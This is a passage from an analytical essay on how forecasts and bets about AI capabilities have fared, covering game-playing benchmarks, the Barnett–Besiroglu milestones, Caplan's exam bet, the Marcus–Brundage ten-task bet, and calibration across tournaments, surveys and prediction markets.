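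The best evidence Cotra had in August came from *AgenticSTS* (2026), a project that built a scaffold specially for the game. Its agents won six of ten runs at Ascension 0 and none of 21 at Ascension 2. An agent that won 10% of its runs would lose 21 in a row about 11% of the time, so the agents may be able to win occasionally at Ascension 2. But their record clearly falls short of a top player's, and the scaffold gave them more help than the forecast allowed.

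Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the two Slay the Spire games. Leading models now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though months earlier they could barely win at all. Chen, Yu and Komiyama cite a higher win rate for the sequel, up to 35% at Ascension 10, from models that operated the game the way a person uses a computer.

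| Player | Game and difficulty | Trained on the game? | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticSTS agents | Sequel, Ascension 0 | No, but specialised scaffold | 6 of 10 |
| AgenticSTS agents | Sequel, Ascension 2 | No, but specialised scaffold | 0 of 21 |
| Leading language models | Sequel, Ascension 10 | No | Up to 35% |
| People who upload their runs | Sequel, Ascension 10 | – | 11–20% |
| AlphaDefect, with search | Sequel, Ascension 10 | Yes | 68–80% |
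| Amber Eye | First game, top difficulty | Yes | 90 of 100 |

The best language models may already do better than the average person who uploads runs, although the figures come from different versions of the game. Cotra's forecast sets a much higher standard. The table has no figure for top human players, but the creator of Amber Eye, which wins 90% of its runs in the first game, describes the program as only "approaching" top-level play. Cotra gave models a 20% chance of meeting the forecast's standard. Unless they improve sharply by 31 December, they will fail, and the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04.

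Excessive caution may explain some of the losses. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, an article on a Japanese games site, describes a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played the first Slay the Spire on its highest difficulty. They struggled late in their runs because they had played too safely. Early caution can backfire because a player who avoids every risk at the start may reach the last boss with a deck too weak to win.

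In July 2025, traders on an easier version of the question, Manifold's *Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0*, put a 25% chance on an AI beating the sequel's easiest level when the game came out. The market's creator wanted a method that would work within days of the release, and considered every attempt with a language model up to then "terrible". Only five people traded, so the price is little more than a few people's opinion. AgenticSTS cites a test of DeepSeek V4 from May 2026, two months after the game's release, with "Plays Terribly" in its title. An early win therefore looks unlikely, though one lucky run might have been enough.

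The market's 42% probability that a language model will reliably beat Ascension 0 by the end of 2027 now looks too low. A model that wins 90% of its runs has a 73% chance of winning three in a row. The market's creator wanted 75%, which the model would exceed with one or two extra attempts. SpireClimb's results suggest that models are about good enough, if the 90% win rate holds for the sequel and their scaffolds satisfy the market's rules.

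### What training on the game can do

AlphaDefect shows that AI can play the game very well when its developers train it to. It learned by playing, making between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions for each character. At 800 decisions per run, that is at least 1.6 million runs per character. Its results carried over to the released game, where it won 645 of 866 runs on a public livestream, almost exactly as many as its creators expected.

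In *Amber Eye*, the hobbyist 8e9f describes similar training for the first game on one desktop computer. The program started with almost no knowledge of how the game works and played 13.8 million games in about a month.

Neither result counts for Cotra's forecast, which was about learning a new game with limited practice. But they do rule out the explanation that the language models lost because the game is too complicated or too random for any AI. Chen and colleagues' program also uses software to calculate the immediate consequences of each card, which is help that a person or a generic scaffold would not provide. Removing these calculations lowered the win rate with one character by 8.3 percentage points.

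### Zelda, and the tasks that nobody attempts

Jessica Taylor's forecast about Zelda rules out heavy practice even more firmly. In the exchange that led to her stone-arrangement puzzles, Christiano asked whether she could name any hard task that she was confident language models would not do soon. She chose finishing *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 3D adventure game from 1998, and said that AI would probably not do it by 2033 under these conditions:

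- The AI plays Zelda games for less than 100 hours in total, including during training. It may train on other games.
- It reads no guides and sees no records of other people's playthroughs.
- It does not use serious bugs to skip large parts of the game.
- Nobody who knows the game well gives it advice or designs rewards to steer its training.

A language model could write a program to play for it, but that program would have to obey the same limits.

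Taylor thought the hard part was planning and solving puzzles in an unfamiliar world. AI had already done well at StarCraft and Dota, but only with a great deal of feedback, which her 100-hour limit rules out. AlphaDefect's training would have exceeded such a limit many times over.

Christiano expected AI to succeed before 2033 but agreed that it probably would not happen soon, for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. A developer would have to train a new language model on data with every mention of Zelda removed. Connecting a model to the game would take tedious engineering, success would have no obvious commercial value, and AI researchers had lost interest in games. He "wildly" guessed that a serious effort would have a 25% chance of success within two years, rising after that.

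The chance of success by a deadline is roughly the chance that someone makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. If there was a one in ten chance that anyone would make the effort Christiano described, his 25% becomes a 2.5% chance that AI finishes the game within two years. Someone who believed this could offer 39:1 odds on failure without thinking the task especially hard.

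Taylor gave no numerical probability, and her forecast has seven years left to run. Recent progress on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat weakens her reasons, because GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. But those games take place on a small grid, while Zelda requires navigating a large 3D world for many hours. Christiano's 25% estimate can be tested only if a developer makes the attempt.

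If 2033 arrives without a success because nobody seriously tried, the doubters will win but will have shown almost nothing about what AI can do. If a serious attempt is certain, someone who gives it an 80% chance of working expects failure with 20% probability, while someone who gives it a 10% chance expects failure with 90% probability, which is 4.5 times as likely. If there is only a 10% chance of an attempt, those probabilities become 92% and 99%, a ratio of about 1.1, so a failure would barely help to show which of them was right.

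Levy beat the leading chess programs of 1978 and 1984, so his wins are good evidence that programs were not yet strong enough to beat him. Tromp's win is weaker evidence about Go programs because Zen did not play. Many people have tried to make language models win at Slay the Spire 2, but Cotra notes that the AgenticSTS agents probably got less practice than her human rival. She doubts that more practice would have made them as good as a top player.

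Marcus and Brundage's bet, which includes a task on video games, avoids this problem by letting its judges rule on tasks that nobody has attempted.

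## Bets on several tasks at once

The video-game task in Marcus and Brundage's bet is one of ten, and Brundage wins if AI can do any eight of them. Bundling tasks makes a bet depend less on one lucky result or badly chosen task. It also makes the odds harder to interpret, because the chance of AI doing eight tasks depends on how the tasks are related as well as how hard each one is.

### Seven milestones by 2026

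In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave AI a more than 30% chance of reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that at most one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026.

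| Milestone | Happened by the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Unclear |
| A single model trained with more than 10^30 operations, or with $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Almost certainly |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, with one try at each | Unclear |
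| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Probably not |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Probably not |

One person took the bet, with each side staking $500. Another took a version that ran to 2030, in which Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500. They needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose.

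Barnett quickly lost confidence in the 2026 bet. Later in 2022, Google reported a big improvement on MATH. Barnett then read the problems for the first time, found many of them routine, and lowered his estimated chance of winning to about 50%. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

No milestone had clearly been met when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each subject. He conceded because he had come to think that he had chosen nearly all the milestones badly, though he still stood by the dishwasher milestone. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so he no longer regarded 80% as a sign of mastery. A reader disagreed, since average people score only about 35%. The computing used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, and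 would pass the bet's threshold if that continued for three and a half years. Incorrect programs could also pass the APPS checks.

He was probably right that he would lose. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 scored 94.8% on a sample of 500 MATH problems, and the Olympiad gold brought the number of milestones met to two. The main doubt is whether the models were trained on test problems, which the bet did not allow and outsiders cannot easily check.

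### What an early concession leaves untested

One reader argued that the bet was meant to test the claim about dangerous AI. A win for Barnett at the deadline would have counted against that claim, so the reader thought that Barnett, who had conceded almost three years early, should now accept it. Barnett refused. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047.

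The reader was right that the claim remained untested, but waiting would not have tested it well either. Two milestones by 2026 are compatible with both dangerous AI by 2029 and Barnett's view that AI can do well on benchmarks long before it transforms the economy.

Conceding early did lose some information. Meeting two of the seven milestones would indicate slower progress than meeting six, and once the losers had paid, nobody had much reason to settle the unclear cases. A concession is also just the loser's forecast of the result. Barnett thought he might still win on a technicality, and one of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if progress was slower than expected.

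### How tasks add up

Suppose each of the seven milestones had an independent 20% chance of occurring. The chance that none occurs is 0.8^7, or 21%, and the chance that exactly one occurs is 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6, or 37%. A bet on "at most one" therefore has only a 58% chance of winning, even though each milestone is unlikely. The even odds would be fair if each milestone had a chance of about 23%.

Some readers thought that the offer did not contradict the original post. Accepting the even-odds bet made sense only for someone who saw at least a 50% chance of two or more milestones being met by 2026, and the post had given its own claim little more than 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of artificial general intelligence, so anyone who thought it might be imminent should give them a much higher probability. The post's author, who had by then retracted it, answered that an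 AI could become dangerous by writing excellent software even if it still could not drive or handle dishes.

Four of the seven milestones are written tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. These four are not independent, because a jump in general reasoning would make all of them more likely at once, though it might do little for the dishwasher task.

A simple model shows the effect of such a common cause. Suppose a jump has a 25% chance of happening, and each milestone has a 65% chance with the jump and a 5% chance without it. Each milestone still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at most one is reached rises to 72%. The second row of the table applies the same model to ten tasks with a 70% chance each. In that case, the jump has a 75% chance of happening, and each task has an 85% chance with it and a 25% chance without it.

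| Event | Tasks independent | Shared jump | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of seven, 20% each | 58% | 72% | 80% |
| At least eight of ten, 70% each | 38% | 62% | 70% |

The common cause improves the doubter's odds in the first row and the optimist's odds in the second. It makes the AI more likely to complete almost all of the tasks or almost none, rather than a number in between. When the AI is unlikely to complete each task, it usually completes none.

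Correlation between the milestones helps the doubter at the start but makes the first success more damaging. If the milestones are independent and one occurs, the chance that the other six all fail is 0.8^6, or 26%. In the shared-jump model, the same success raises the probability of a jump from 25% to 81%, and the doubter's chance of winning falls to 14%.

People disagreed in this way about the improvement on MATH. Barnett thought it showed mainly that MATH was easy, which has few implications for the other milestones. A reader who was confident of beating him even without MATH proposed a second bet that replaced MATH with another milestone. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

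### Five A grades out of six

Barnett took the optimistic side of another bet in January 2023. ChatGPT had just got a D on Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that he doubted AI would be an exception.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one try at each. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, who may replace that exam with an earlier one.

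Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that, "to my surprise and no small dismay", it scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 were a coin toss between A and B, the AI would get five or more As only 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time. Caplan's expectations therefore implied about an 89% chance of winning, although at equal stakes he needed only 50% to break even.

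Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him that it had not. To check whether this or luck explained the earlier result, he gave the model a newer exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 74, where an A required 50.

Even so, one A is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bet requires As on five of six exams. An AI with an 80% chance of an A on each exam would win 66% of the time if the exams were independent, and one with a 90% chance would win 89% of the time. The exams are probably not independent, because the same person writes and grades them all. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett (2023) graded the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that current AI could win the bet.

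Caplan did not concede. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. In February 2025, traders in a related market listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance at 7%. There is no public sign of a settlement, and he has until January 2029 to run the official test. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that he will very probably lose.

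### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are much less alike than six economics exams. They fall into groups by the kind of person who can do them:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow the plot of a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines.
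- **The most accomplished people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Most of the tasks come from a list that Marcus (2024) published after offering Elon Musk a $1 million bet. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus would have won if the best people could do even one piece of intellectual work that AI could not. He allowed that AI might do some of the tasks on his list, "but all of them?" Requiring every task makes success much less likely. If AI has a 90% chance of doing each of ten independent tasks, it has a 35% chance of doing all ten and a 93% chance of doing at least eight.

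Bets that depend on several conditions can also put the sceptic at a disadvantage. Kling (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, discusses a bet that the sceptic wins only if every one of a set of economic conditions holds. One condition is that no occupational category loses half its jobs within three years. Kling thought this rash, because some tiny category might shrink that much. With 500 independent categories, each with a 0.1% chance of shrinking that much, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did.

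Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be done, each would need a chance of about 89%. But the tasks are not equally hard. Prize-worthy books, screenplays and discoveries are three of the ten, and Brundage can miss only two. Even if AI does the other seven, it must also do at least one of these three for him to win. For a 91% chance of that, each would need a chance of about 55% if they were independent.

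Brundage's chances are lower if the three tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or fail together. The book and screenplay tasks may well be linked in this way, since both require original writing that demanding judges admire.

The mathematics task is itself a bundle of 20 conversions. After a mathematician raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, and defined success as converting all 20 correctly. A system that converts 95% of such proofs correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, though the judges make the final decision.

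In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At that probability, Brundage's side of the bet had an expected loss of about $16,300. On the same site, the forecasts were 99% that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and 90% that it would convert arbitrary proofs. These forecasts allow two more years than the bet, but even with the same deadline they would be consistent with Brundage's 17%, since ten independent tasks with a 60% chance each give a 17% chance of eight or more successes.

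Scott Alexander, in *Links For January 2025* (2025), agreed with Besiroglu and others that Brundage had accepted terms too favorable to Marcus. The threshold supports this view, because Marcus would still win if AI could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do and could also convert the proofs.

Marcus (2025) also made a forecast with an earlier deadline, saying with "high confidence" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was right. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four, and Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, doubted that any system had solved even one. Traders had put the chance of an AI solving more than four at 28%, according to a September 2025 list on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, for a Brier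 score of 0.08. Marcus gave no probability, so his forecast has no score.

The main bet is still open in late 2026. It has just over a year to run, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. The game task looks more achievable since GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, although most commercial games are far more complicated. AI has also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. Long creative work seems further off. In August, Cotra's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI clearly could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired human one. If AI still cannot write the books and screenplays by the deadline, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-worthy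 discovery.

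## The record across many forecasts

People tend to retell individual bets because of how they ended, so a collection of them can't show how often doubters are right. Tournaments and surveys are better evidence, because their organisers choose the questions and the forecasters before anyone knows the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest of these exercises to cover AI alongside other dangers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts on their own, then debated them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with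 a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of those were about the best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Barnett and Besiroglu had also used MATH and MMLU in their bet. The table shows the chance each group had given to the results that AI reached.

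| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

With the forecasts of Olympiad gold included, the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

These percentages differ from odds on a bet, because the thresholds are the scores AI later reached, which nobody knew in 2022. If each figure is the chance of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. The superforecasters averaged 12% on the three tests. If the tests were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average that low about once in 120 tries. The experts averaged 30%, which would happen about once in eight tries and could easily be bad luck. But the tests weren't independent, because better language models raised all three scores, so the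 superforecasters' misses are closer to one error than to three.

In the same tournament, the superforecasters were too optimistic about two other new technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

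The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who bets against every dramatic development gets the same advantage, but the rule would have done badly on the AI tests.

### Steinhardt's contests

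In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher whose group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and added his own forecasts in the second year.

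| Deadline | Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | Hypermind: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU | Hypermind: 57.1% | About 68% |
| June 2023 | MATH | Steinhardt: slightly above the result | 69.6% |
| June 2023 | MMLU | Steinhardt: somewhat below the result | 86.4% |
| June 2023 | MMLU | Hypermind, in July 2022: 72.5% | 86.4% |

The 2022 forecast for MATH was 12.7%, which proved too low when Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June, the day the round ended. The record until then had been about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the round had ended a day earlier.

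The forecast was still poor, because it gave almost no chance to a score as high as 50.3%. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, four years after Google's result.

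AI researchers might have made worse predictions than Hypermind's forecasters, who expected AI to score 52% on the MATH test by June 2025. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt was surprised by the 52% forecast, and AI passed that score within two years of it.

One commenter thought forecasters should have been less certain about such a new test. Few people had tried to get a high score on it, so the low record was weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve. The commenter pointed to Lambada, an earlier language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

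On a test of recognising images altered to fool the program, however, models improved somewhat more slowly than Hypermind's forecasters had predicted.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were the best calibrated in the second year, and that Hypermind's were the furthest below the results. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower than it turned out to be, and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be. Both results were near the middle of his range, but two results are too few to establish that he was well calibrated.

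By the last deadline, June 2025, o1 had already come close to a perfect score on MATH. Metaculus ran its own version of the contest, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which closed that month but had still not been resolved in October.

### A better year for forecasters

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the results. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey included FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

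| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a fifth benchmark, the cybersecurity test Cybench.

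AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and its X account, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, the respondents expected rapid progress on benchmarks and were roughly right. Those who thought such machines would take longer were about as accurate as the rest.

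The close match on FrontierMath also depended heavily on timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported that it had scored 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered in the preceding weeks. The 40% forecast was accurate because it included later answers from people who had seen o3's score.

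Ajeya Cotra took the survey on 13 December 2024, a week before the announcement, and came third. In January 2026 she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her forecasts are a useful exception to the general pattern because she recorded them in advance and overestimated AI's progress.

Forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and Cotra expected about $17 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology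 as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

### Progress overtakes the forecasts again

In 2026 AI outpaced even fairly optimistic forecasts. Cotra predicted in January that by December models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March she thought this was clearly too cautious. In August she reviewed ten other forecasts, on games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics, and estimated on Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

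Her probabilities may nevertheless prove well calibrated. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance, so she expected AI to do four of the first group and one of the second by the end of the year. By August AI had done two of the easier tasks and probably a third, and a four-minute video with a coherent plot seemed likely to follow. Of the harder tasks, it had come close only to writing a publishable mathematics paper: it had found proofs good enough for a top journal, but people doubted that it could explain them well enough. If the final counts are four and one, her forecasts will match the results exactly even though progress was faster than she expected, because the counts don't show how early AI did each task.

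Cotra also warns that her tasks may make AI look better than it is. She chose them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

The writer Benjamin Todd reached a stronger conclusion in October in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many of the forecasts he reviewed come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that began in 2025 and puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

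Forecasts of FrontierMath show how quickly expectations became outdated.

| Forecaster | When | Deadline | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, before o3 | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Below 24% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents, all | November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd | August 2025 | End of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | End of 2026 | About 80% | 94% by September 2026 |

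Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet he expected less by the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents expected by the end of 2025. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on whom it asks. Todd also predicted a score of 97% for 2030, which AI nearly reached in 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change did not last. He also expected scores to gain the same number of points each time, but a score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. This mistake makes forecasts far too low when the first results are in single figures, although a score cannot keep doubling as it approaches 100%.

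Todd's list is small, and he chose it himself. Three of his five formal forecasts were still within the range he had given. The other two, for FrontierMath and the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. His prediction that AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

The largest errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

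### Predictions that people volunteer

Collections of public statements suggest the opposite. Jessica Taylor, whose forecast about stone puzzles was wrong, gathers predictions about AI every year and grades the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded 12 about that year. Nine overestimated AI. Of the other three, her own forecast about easy word puzzles underestimated it, Marcus's forecast about his ten tasks was correct, and one about training methods was partly correct.

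One of the nine came from Victor Taelin, who said in April 2024 that no GPT would ever solve his symbol puzzle. Later that year he said he would bet up to $100,000 that his own company, HOC, would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined it as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Taelin was too pessimistic about language models and too optimistic about his own alternative, so forecasters can't be sorted simply into doubters and optimists.

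Taylor notes that her sample favours optimists, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. Nine errors out of 12 show that bold claims with short deadlines often fail, even when progress is fast, but the sample is too skewed to show that forecasters in general expect too much.

Such claims can fail by a small margin. Only one of the nine included a probability, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast failed, with a Brier score of 0.36, but AI seems to have solved such a problem about nine months after the deadline. Similarly, Todd writes that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

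The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was far less wrong than most of the claims in Taylor's list. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. They helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work. But its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

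### Calibration on Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting platforms hold many more AI questions than any survey. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (July 2021) covers 41 Metaculus questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. It uses the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. These forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did.

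If the forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, the chance of so few successes would be 2.5%. The questions were probably not independent, so luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure implies. The Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what the forecasters should have expected if their probabilities were right. An average score can hide this kind of bias because when an event doesn't happen, forecasts below 50% score better than if it had, and those above 50% score worse. The extra failures helped some forecasts about as much as they hurt others.

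Dillon also looked at 16 questions that asked for a number. Eight results implied faster progress than forecasters expected, and eight implied slower progress. But the forecasters were overconfident. They had given each of their ranges a 50% chance of containing the result, so about eight results should have fallen inside, and only two did.

A larger study by Metaculus in 2023 covered 64 yes-or-no questions on AI. The community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Both beat a constant forecast of 50%. In a simulation, even perfectly calibrated forecasters scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration, though 64 questions are too few to establish it. The questions also covered laws, funding and company decisions, so the score is only indirect evidence about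 forecasts of what AI can do.

The mix of questions matters because errors on different kinds of question can cancel out. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Javier Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. He found no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.

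Manifold has markets much more like the bets on puzzles, but their closing prices are poor evidence of calibration. One trader created three markets on whether language models would solve particular problems by the end of 2023. The problems were a set of probability questions, a game with urns, and a mathematical proof. The last prices were 9%, 3% and 6%, according to Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets. Accrue lists all three markets as resolved but doesn't show the outcomes. The low prices suggest that all three resolved "No", but two of the markets had no more than 11 traders.

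Even if the doubters did win, those prices would be little evidence of their foresight, because traders often know the answer by the time a market closes. Accrue's list of another creator's markets includes one on whether AI would score 85% on MMLU by the end of June 2023. Its last price was 99%, but GPT-4 had already passed that score in March. The same problem affects a Metaculus question about a test of graduate-level science, romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024). The final forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%, but the question stayed open for 11 days after OpenAI announced o3. A fair test of calibration would compare prices from a fixed time before each deadline with the outcomes.

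### Which way the errors went

In the table, "too slow" means that forecasters expected less progress than occurred.

| Source | Forecasts made | Horizon | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon, yes-or-no questions | By 2021 | Under a year | Probably too fast |
| Prieto, Metaculus tournament | From 2019 | Six months to over six years | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power and papers |
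| Steinhardt, Hypermind forecasts | 2021 | Under a year | Too slow on MATH and MMLU, too fast on altered images |
| Steinhardt, own forecasts | 2022 | About a year | Small errors both ways |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | Two to three years | Too slow on AI |
| AI Digest | 2024–2025 | About a year | Mixed on benchmarks, too slow on revenue |
| Cotra | December 2024 | About a year | Too fast on most benchmarks, too slow on revenue |
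| Taylor's collection | 2023–2025 | Months to about two years | Mostly too fast |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Under a year | Too fast |
| Todd, panel forecasts | From August 2025 | Up to about 16 months | Mostly too slow |
| Cotra | January 2026 | About a year | Too slow |

Some forecasts made about a year ahead overestimated AI progress and others underestimated it, so the time horizon does not explain the direction of the error. Who made the forecast seems to matter more. People who volunteered bold predictions usually expected too much progress, while superforecasters asked about benchmarks usually expected too little.

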